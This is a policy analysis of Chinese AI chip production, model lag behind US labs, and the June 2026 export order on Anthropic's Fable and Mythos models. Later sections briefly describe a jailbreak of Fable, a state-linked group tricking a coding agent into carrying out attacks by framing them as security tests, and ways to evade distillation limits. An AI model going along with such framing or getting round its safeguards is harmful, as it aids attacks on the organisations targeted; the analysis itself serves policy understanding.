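The research group Epoch AI, in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. It puts Nvidia's output at 4.5 million and 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI measures this in "H100-equivalents", mostly by dividing each chip's speed with 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's projected 2026 output is 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. At the end of the uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, the figure is 6%.

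Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power that Chinese chipmakers produce, which would put the national total near 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The American total also includes chips from companies other than Nvidia. Broadcom, which supplies Google with its TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's current B300 does 4-bit arithmetic almost seven times as fast as the 950DT, though its memory is only twice as fast. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar but no more memory speed per dollar.

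Huawei's real price is probably higher. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, about $37,000, for a 950DT card in September, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. At that price, Nvidia's advantage per dollar grows to about six times the arithmetic and nearly twice the memory speed. Cambricon, a rival chip designer in Beijing, raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%.

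China's share of the world's installed computing power is larger than its share of production, because it has also imported chips. Since 2022, about 10% of AI compute has ended up in China and 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's count of chip ownership, which excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

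### Memory is the limit now, and lithography later

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many chips Huawei can make in 2026. Epoch AI worked out its production from the memory available:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM that smugglers brought in during 2025 |
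| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

These are middle estimates, and Epoch AI calls the smuggling figures highly speculative. Each 950 counts as about half an H100, so the 950s supply about 540,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents and the 910Cs supply the rest. Chips with foreign memory therefore provide more than two-fifths of Huawei's computing power for the year.

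That share will be hard to sustain. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in late 2024, before US controls on it took effect, and the stockpile should run out in 2026. Many of the processors inside the 910C were also foreign. Huawei got about $500 million worth from TSMC in 2024 through an intermediary that hid who the buyer was.

Huawei designed the 950PR around its shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A language model answers a question in two stages. In "prefill" it processes the whole question at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory. In "decode" it writes the answer piece by piece and repeatedly reads its weights from memory. Slow memory delays prefill less than decode, so Huawei built the 950PR for prefill and saved its HBM for the 950DT.

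Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will depend mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. CXMT was starting about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and the forecast Epoch AI uses has it reaching 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Progress may be slower than that. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet, although Huawei was shipping some without naming its supplier. Epoch AI expects Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, to produce just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Huawei could spend two years returning to roughly its 2026 level.

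Memory will matter less as CXMT expands. Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM into two parts:

gap in computing power = gap in usable memory × gap in computing power per gigabyte

The gap in total computing power is the gap in memory multiplied by the gap in computing power per gigabyte. That is a factor of about 200 in 2026 (73 × 2.7) and about 100 in 2028 (11 × 9). China can reduce the gap in memory by building factories, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte grows because Nvidia's processors improve faster.

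Lithography is a large part of why Chinese chipmaking lags. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips fits 224 million. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print its finest patterns with older DUV machines, exposing the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes time, costs money and adds a chance of error. SMIC's next process should raise density by only 20%, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-made advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

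Huawei can compensate with larger chips, but large chips are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the yield (the share of chips that work) drops exponentially with area. Epoch AI illustrates this by assuming that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work:

yield = 0.7^(area ÷ 137)

At that defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips would work. The 910C contains two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and 18% of pieces that size would work. Huawei cut the pieces in the 950 to about 400 square millimetres, which would raise the yield to 35%. The starting figure of 70% is an assumption, so these are not SMIC's actual yields, but they show why Huawei would accept a smaller chip.

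A ban on chips takes effect sooner than a ban on the equipment used to make them. A chip ban stops lawful deliveries at once. The buyer then relies on stocks, smuggled chips and domestic makers, and the ban matters less as those makers improve. An equipment ban does little at first because factories keep the machines they have, and SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips with its DUV machines. The ban starts to matter when factories need to make denser chips. The country then has to develop its own version of a machine that took ASML and its partners two decades to develop.

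Huawei hopes to get around its lithography limits by stacking one layer of logic on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. It says this raised the density of its 2026 phone processor by 54% and cut power use by 41%. Stacking is harder for AI chips because they are larger and both layers have to work. At the yields above, about half of two-layer phone chips would work (0.7 × 0.7), but only 1% or 2% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre chips would. The first folded Ascend is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to stack its own, denser chips.

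This route also exposes a gap in the equipment controls, which don't cover most of the machines that bond two layers together. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. The controls do cover some of the tools Huawei would need to stack three or more layers.

Even under an optimistic forecast, China would still be well behind in AI chip production in 2030. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year if China's output of HBM wafers grows to 18 times its level at the end of 2026. That is at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

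### The H200 offer

In 2026 the United States offered to sell China the H200, which partly tested Huang's claim that chip sales would slow Chinese rivals. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, and it is about twice as fast as anything Huawei makes.

The Trump administration announced the plan on 8 December 2025. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, opposed it, calling the H200 the most powerful AI chip that Washington had ever approved for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the plan into effect on 15 January 2026. Chips below a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided they were already on sale in the United States. Besides capping sales to China at half of US shipments, the rule set these conditions:

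- The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and describe its physical security.
- The application must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
- A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on model weights trained on them to users missing from the application, unless BIS agrees.

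President Trump also wanted the government to receive 25% of the revenue. On the day the rule took effect, he imposed a 25% duty on such chips that enter the United States on their way to foreign customers. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but only exports from the United States qualified for case-by-case review, so chips for China had to pass through the United States, where the duty applied. The law firm Baker McKenzie concludes that the rule and the duty together carried out the president's December announcement.

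BIS expected only about 100 extra licence applications a year, and the Chinese government then discouraged purchases, as Graylin and Rosenwasser reported. By spring the shipments had stalled. *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, based on orders for the 950PR. In June, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) described the two companies as set to dominate China's AI server market. Analysts later suggested that Chinese chips would supply 90% of that market, according to *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware).

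So allowing sales of American chips did not slow China's move to its own, because Beijing can refuse the chips. This is weaker evidence about what open trade would have done, since the offer came after three years of bans, Washington could withdraw it at any time, and Chinese buyers had to tell a foreign government who used their computers. Beijing may have been rejecting those terms rather than American chips in general.

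The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, argues that selling Nvidia chips to China would do little to hold back Huawei. Equipment controls limit how many chips Chinese companies can make, and Beijing can create demand for those chips by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure. September's price rises support the point about supply. When a company cannot make more chips, extra demand raises its prices rather than its output, so Nvidia would have taken few sales from Huawei in 2026. Competition from Nvidia's H200 might still have lowered Huawei's prices and left it with less money to develop future chips.

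But the sales would have given China much more computing power. A million H200s would equal at least a million H100s, more than Huawei's entire output for 2026. Beijing gave up a large short-term gain to protect its own industry.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most measurements compare open-weight models with the best closed ones. The leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American, so this is a useful, though imperfect, way to compare the two countries.

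*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. Several earlier flagship open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind on release.

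The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon can buy all the advanced chips it can afford, so chip controls cannot explain its delay. A company may spend less on a model it plans to give away. The lag of open-weight models therefore reflects business decisions as well as access to chips.

Epoch AI finds a similar lag for Chinese models, averaging four months since January 2026. On its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, the gap was 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, but the increase is too small to show that China is falling further behind.

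Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looks instead at how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time the task takes a person. Closed models manage tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones do, and their limit doubles every 5.5 months, which gives a lag of

5.5 × log₂ 1.74 ≈ 4.4 months

In these data, the limit for open models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. Neither of Epoch AI's averages suggests that they are catching up, so this projection needs more evidence.

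Open models lag further behind closed ones on tests that developers cannot prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, a lag of four to six months when the questions are public and eight to ten months when they are private. The gap also varies by subject. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier.

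All these comparisons use models the public can use. Raschka points out that American laboratories may have had better models in private for some time. Chinese laboratories may have too.

### Calculating the delay

A simple formula shows how much delay a shortage of compute should cause. Suppose the leading country trains a model with an amount of compute C, and a second country has k times less. The second country's supply grows g-fold each year, while better methods cut the compute needed for the same ability r-fold each year. After t years it has (C ÷ k) × g^t and needs C ÷ r^t. These are equal when (rg)^t = k, so

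lag = ln k ÷ ln(rg) years

If k = 5, r = 3 and g = 2, the lag is 1.61 ÷ 1.79, or about 0.9 years. The earlier delay estimates for a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute assumed that the rival's supply did not grow (g = 1).

Current estimates put k at about 7 if it compares the two countries' shares of installed compute since 2022, 14 if it compares the data centres at Horinger and in Tennessee, and 26 if it compares Huawei's and Nvidia's output in 2026. For g, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. China may not match that growth, since Huawei's output could be nearly flat until 2028. *The Closing Window* gives a range of 3 to 60 for r.

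| Basis of comparison | k | g | Lag if r = 3 | Lag if r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute | 7 | 2.5 | 12 months | 5 months |
| Largest data centres | 14 | 2.5 | 16 months | 6 months |
| Huawei and Nvidia output | 26 | 2.5 | 19 months | 8 months |
| The same, with no growth in China's supply | 26 | 1 | 36 months | 10 months |

The measured gap of three to four months is shorter than all of these. For the shares of installed compute to explain a four-month gap, methods would have to improve about 137-fold a year, more than twice the highest estimate. The gap of eight to ten months on private tests is easier to explain, since a nine-month lag needs only about a fivefold improvement each year.

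One reason for the difference is that companies, rather than countries, train models. American compute is divided among several large developers and their customers, while a Chinese company might gather an unusually large share of its country's chips for one project. If the best-equipped Chinese developer had a third as much training compute as its American rival, the lag with r = 3 and g = 2.5 would be about six and a half months.

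Other omissions make the formula too favourable to the country that is behind. It counts all H100-equivalents as equally useful, although Huawei's software gets less out of its chips than Nvidia's does. It assumes that the country can use every new method immediately. It also leaves out the compute that researchers need to discover methods, so a country with few chips may depend on what others publish.

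The value of k can also change, so a shortage that seems modest today can cause a much longer delay later. Suppose k is 7, methods improve threefold a year, and China's supply stays flat. The lag is then 21 months. If American supply grows 2.5-fold over the next year, k rises to 17.5 and the lag to 31 months.

The largest omission is the compute needed to run a model. Two countries may have equally good models, but if one has a seventh of the computing power, it can run only about a seventh as many copies. This matters more as companies use AI agents, which work through long tasks and use far more compute than chatbots giving short replies. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing power grew 2.6-fold.

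Huawei does somewhat better at running models, which depends heavily on memory speed. If it used only Chinese HBM, its 2026 output would have 1.4% of the total memory bandwidth of Nvidia's, compared with about 0.5% of the arithmetic speed. Its share of bandwidth would rise to 3.2% in 2028. That is still so small that China would need smuggled or older imported chips to run much of its AI.

Revenue is a rough measure of how widely people use each country's models. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Some of that difference comes from lower prices and free models rather than a shortage of chips.

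### What the shortage does to Chinese developers

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. What DeepSeek did afterwards is better evidence than his statement, because a company that wants more chips has a reason to complain.

According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek ran most of its service on Western hardware. The main difficulty was the software for Chinese chips, which Epoch AI describes as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

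This weakness may not last. Developers who have no alternative to Ascend report its faults to Huawei, which can then fix the software and improve the next chip. Nvidia improved its own platform this way by working with leading AI companies. Chip controls give Huawei more such customers, as Huang has warned, but the best Chinese laboratories, which would be the most demanding of them, can use smuggled and rented Nvidia chips instead.

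### Why the gap is still small

**Leaked chips.** By Epoch AI's middle estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Taking them away would leave China with two-thirds as much and raise k by half. On the formula, with r = 3 and g = 2.5, this would add only

ln 1.5 ÷ ln 7.5 ≈ 0.2 years, or about two and a half months

Two and a half months is large relative to a four-month gap, but it cannot account for most of the difference between that gap and the 12 to 19 months the formula gives, even with rented chips added.

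**Better algorithms.** Chatham House attributes DeepSeek's low costs to better memory management and AI-generated training data. SemiAnalysis reports that Chinese companies have also learned to process many users' requests together and to use separate chips for processing prompts and generating responses. These methods help, but American developers can use them too. Better algorithms alone explain a small gap only if they improve much faster than most estimates suggest, or if Chinese developers have methods their rivals lack.

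A developer that uses distillation, which means training on a better model's answers, can skip some of the expensive work of learning how to produce them. Its model should then do better on the kinds of questions the better model has already answered than on unfamiliar ones. The wider gap on private benchmarks than on public ones fits this prediction, but it fits equally well if developers tune their models to public tests, so benchmark results alone cannot show how much distillation contributes.

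**Delayed effects.** China's AI industry built its 2026 models while it still had imported chips, a large stock of foreign memory and legal access to rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The memory is now running out, and the rule on renting gives existing data centres until February 2027 to get licences. If compute is as important as supporters of chip controls believe, the gap should widen during 2027 and 2028, first in how many people and agents Chinese models can serve and then in the models' ability. If the gap stays at three or four months while China's supply stalls, algorithms and distillation are probably more important than chips.

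The evidence so far suggests that several of these causes contribute. The stockpile is the best documented, and because of it, the small gap in 2026 is a poor guide to how controls on equipment and memory will work by 2030.

### Whether controls made Chinese companies more inventive

Chatham House treats China's efficient AI models as a response to the chip controls. It cites DeepSeek and Huawei's 2023 Mate 60 Pro phone as "rational market responses". Both are successes, and there is no comparison group, so they cannot show what the same companies would have achieved with all the chips they wanted.

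A convincing study would compare developers that lost access to chips with similar developers that did not, before and after October 2022. It would also have to count failures, such as DeepSeek's training run on Ascend, and the work that engineers set aside to deal with the shortage. The comparison is difficult because the controls affected every large Chinese developer at about the same time. American developers are an obvious alternative group, but they differ in money, data and customers, and they have their own reasons to save compute, which is one of their largest costs. Epoch AI thinks American laboratories may well be separating prefill from decode too, so a technique that looks like an adaptation to sanctions may be one that everyone would have adopted anyway.

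The case is stronger for hardware, where Huawei has designed some chips around particular shortages. It chose slower memory for the 950PR because HBM was scarce, and it started folding phone chips because SMIC could not print denser ones. But the 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C, so the slower memory only partly makes up for the lack of HBM.

Even a real increase in inventiveness would shorten the lag only modestly. If the controls caused methods to improve fourfold a year instead of threefold, the lag would fall from 12 months to 10, with k = 7 and g = 2.5.

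## Whether access to AI models can be restricted

People who cannot buy or rent enough chips may still be able to use a model that runs on someone else's chips. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict this kind of use for the first time. The episode is the best evidence so far on whether a government can withhold a model that is already on sale.

### Eighteen days in June

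Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners in a programme called Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive work.

Three days later, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Effective immediately, the company needed a licence before any foreign national in any country, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

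On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter, which also exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable remained unavailable. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, DW reports, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions.

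### Why the government acted

The reported reasons for the order are hard to reconcile. In the letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But the letter was prompted by a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had found in Fable. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

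A single source also reported that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions this report and Anthropic's reply that the government never raised the matter. Officials have not cleared up the confusion. S&P Global reports that at a congressional hearing in July, BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler declined to confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report about the role of Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

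Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had given only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found them too, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model it tested could write the one demonstration attack in the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

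The company ran these tests itself, on a product it wanted back on sale. They covered only what the Amazon researchers had got Fable to produce, so a more thorough bypass might have revealed something worse. If the results are right, though, the order withheld an ability that anyone could get from a Chinese developer.

Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the control. Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it simply because it has a dangerous ability. The first standard would cover few models, but officials would need to know what every other model in the world can do. The second is easier to apply but could cover almost every leading model. The best argument for it is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. In the letter *Recent Application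 of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether the department had tested them all against one standard.

Each of the reported fears also calls for a different remedy. Better filters help against jailbreaks, closer customer checks help against military users, and limits on heavy use help against copying. Fable came back with a better filter, a small AI system that examines requests and blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The new filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic's published commitments to the government include early testing and information sharing but no check on nationality. This suggests that the jailbreak was the main worry and that officials used export control to force Anthropic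 to fix it.

### Whether using a model is an export

Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might have been trying to control: the weights, dangerous answers, and any use of the running model.

Model weights fit export law best because they are technology that one person can hand to another. But ordinary users of Fable never receive the weights, so a control on them would mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including researchers the company might need to repair the model.

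Some answers might also qualify as controlled technology, such as instructions for building a controlled hacking tool. Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not specify any kind of answer. Mayer Brown adds that the letter did not identify any controlled item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use.

The government's claim that it could control use of the running model was its newest and weakest. BIS's earlier opinions that remote use of software is not an export were still on its website, and the pending Remote Access Security Act would have been unnecessary if BIS already had the power to control such use.

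Harvard Law Review answers the likely objection about distillation with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of reconstruction does not count, the possibility of distillation probably should not either.

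The order's worldwide scope was another problem. The military intelligence regulation that Lutnick cited applies to particular countries, while the order applied even to someone like a Canadian accountant. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's legal powers. Commerce withdrew the order a week later. BIS's November rule on renting chips did not rely on the theory that remote use is an export.

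### Easy to switch off, hard to divide

Anthropic stopped all lawful use of both models within hours of the order. It could act this quickly because a hosted model has one developer, which can see every request and refuse any of them.

It failed at excluding some users while keeping others. A developer may know a customer's email address and payment card, but neither shows citizenship. A passport would not be enough either, because US export law does not count permanent residents as foreign persons. Under the order, a Canadian with a green card could have used Fable, but one on a work visa could not.

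Users at business customers are even harder to identify. Many businesses reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. The developer can see which company is paying, but often not which employee sent a request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a request may also come from an internal tool or an autonomous agent. An American company could break the rule if its sales software automatically passed a foreign employee's question to Fable.

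The order also had harmful side effects and left substitutes available. American customers lost the models along with everyone else, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of allied countries. Anyone who wanted only the ability described in Amazon's report could have switched to one of the other models that Anthropic tested.

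### Checking people, customers or countries

A developer with more warning could have tried something more selective:

| Method | What the developer checks | Main weakness | Time to introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Documents from each user | Borrowed identities, and business customers' staff | Probably months |
| Approved customers | An organisation and its security | Shuts out most legitimate users | Days or weeks |
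| Regional blocks | Location, payment details and company ownership | Disguised locations, resellers and front companies | Already in use |

Banks routinely check identities, so AI developers could too, but even rare errors add up when there are many users. Anthropic described Fable as a model for hundreds of millions of people. If 200 million people went through a check that was wrong once in a thousand times, it would wrongly admit or refuse 200,000 of them. Checks are more practical when only a few users need them. A developer could keep strict filters for the public and ask for documents only from people who want help with advanced security work.

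Approved-customer lists already work roughly this way. Mythos was available only to selected partners from the start, and the government's letter of 26 June kept that restriction. Commerce exempted the partners' foreign employees, so it stopped sorting individuals by nationality and relied on the organisations instead.

OpenAI used a similar list that day when it launched GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that the US government approved each partner individually. OpenAI said this approval process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared a wider release in early July. The public therefore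 waited about two weeks.

Access lists can include foreigners. OpenAI has set up special access to its cyber tools for partners in Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and several European countries. Such a list can give defenders a head start, but one careless member can let outsiders in. If the unconfirmed report about a China-linked group and Mythos is true, outsiders got into one of the most exclusive programmes within days or weeks.

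Regional blocks would have matched the order's stated legal basis much better. Anthropic and OpenAI already refuse to serve users in mainland China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies elsewhere with majority owners in countries it does not serve. Commerce could have required licences only for China, Russia and similar countries, and Anthropic could have kept Fable running for everyone else. But such an order would have added little to what the company was already doing.

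People do get around these blocks. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in Shanghai appear to be in Singapore, and a reseller can open accounts for customers who are barred from opening their own. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a case from September 2025, when Anthropic discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded. The group tricked the model into treating the attacks as security tests and had it do an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

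The same case shows the advantage of hosting. Anthropic could watch what the group was doing because every request passed through its servers. When a block fails to keep a group out, the developer may still notice the group and close its account, which nobody can do once the group has its own copy of a model.

### Stealing weights and copying answers

A thief who steals the weights escapes all of these checks. Copying them takes time because the file is large. A model with 2.8 trillion weights, stored at four bits each, fills 1.4 terabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit a second,

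copying time = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes × 8 ÷ 10^9 bits per second ≈ 3.1 hours

Limiting outgoing data from the servers that hold the weights to a hundredth of that speed would stretch the theft to about 13 days, giving the developer's security staff more time to notice. This need not slow the service much, because answers to users are mostly text and take up little space. The limit would not stop an employee from walking out with a storage drive. Anthropic also offers Fable through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so those companies' security may matter too.

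Export controls do little against theft, because thieves ignore licensing rules. The controls can still stop a developer from sending weights to a poorly guarded data centre abroad, as the 2025 control on weights would have done had it been enforced.

Distillation uses a model's answers to train another model, so a rival can do it without breaking in. Harvard Law Review notes that Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, have extracted abilities from its models this way. In 2026 the US government accused Chinese developers of the same practice. The American laboratories compete with the companies they accuse, and they can see the questions but not the training that follows, so their reports are better evidence that the copying happens than of how much it helps.

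Simple limits on use are easy to get round. Suppose a rival wants 10 million answers and spreads the work over 20,000 accounts for 50 days. It needs to ask only ten questions a day from each account, as an ordinary customer might. If each answer is 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and a million tokens cost $25, all the answers cost $250,000, which is very little for a company that trains large models.

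The developer has to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or thousands of similar questions, and it can hide the model's intermediate reasoning to make the answers less useful for training. A list of approved customers would be more effective, since twenty known organisations could not easily disguise millions of strange requests. But it would cut off everyone else, and a developer that earns its money from millions of customers could not do that for long.

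A rival that uses distillation still needs chips and a fairly capable model of its own to train. Restricting use can slow a rival that depends heavily on copying, but the rival keeps any answers it has already collected.

### A model anyone can download

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, about two weeks after Fable came back, and promised to publish all its weights by 27 July. On 23 July the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test AI models for their governments, published a joint assessment of what K3 could do in cyberattacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* gives the main results:

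| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, out of 41, in which the model could run any code it chose | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The 41 tasks come from ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test of whether models can exploit recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% overall, against 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. K3 made partial progress on these tasks but never achieved the most serious outcome. It did better on the simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through.

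One success in ten attempts is weak evidence about how often K3 would succeed. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If the true rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Real attacks would probably be less successful than the simulated ones. The simulated network had weak defences. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has also found that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, so a competent defender might respond after the first failed attempt. K3 is a greater threat to a small hospital with old software than to a large company with good security.

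The institutes switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure the most the models could do, but ordinary customers have to use them with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The weaker, downloadable K3 may therefore be more useful to a criminal who cannot get past Fable's filters.

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At four bits each, they would fit in the memory of 18 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each, though a working system needs somewhat more. Eighteen H100s cost about $560,000 to buy, at $31,000 each, or $36 an hour to rent, at $2 each. Most hobbyists couldn't afford to buy them, but a criminal group easily could. Eighteen is also far below the 760 H100s at which the November rule on renting applies.

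Nobody can switch off K3 the way Anthropic switched off Fable, even if Moonshot deletes its own copy or the US government bans American websites from hosting the weights. Users can also change the weights to weaken any remaining safeguards.

The June order raised the question of whether Washington should restrict open-weight models from American developers. In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), former State Department official Chris McGuire said that if the administration took the June incident at face value, it could not consistently permit an open-weight model at Mythos's level. He guessed that open models might reach that level in about eight months. A U.S. ban would bind American companies but would not stop Moonshot, a Chinese company, from publishing its models. The Chinese government has more power over Moonshot's releases, and *Sovereign by necessity?* suggests that it might restrict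 future ones if, for example, attackers used Chinese models against Chinese interests.

Withholding a closed model delays access to its capabilities until somebody publishes a model as good, which in cybersecurity has recently taken about six or seven months. Defenders can use that time best if they have the better model themselves, so an order that also takes it away from them wastes part of the delay.

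### Earlier controls on software

In the early 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition. Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them. Companies could generally export only weak versions, often with 40-bit keys. There are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 40-bit keys, and by 1995 researchers with ordinary computers could try them all in days. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 2^88 times as many 128-bit keys, far too many for any computer to try.

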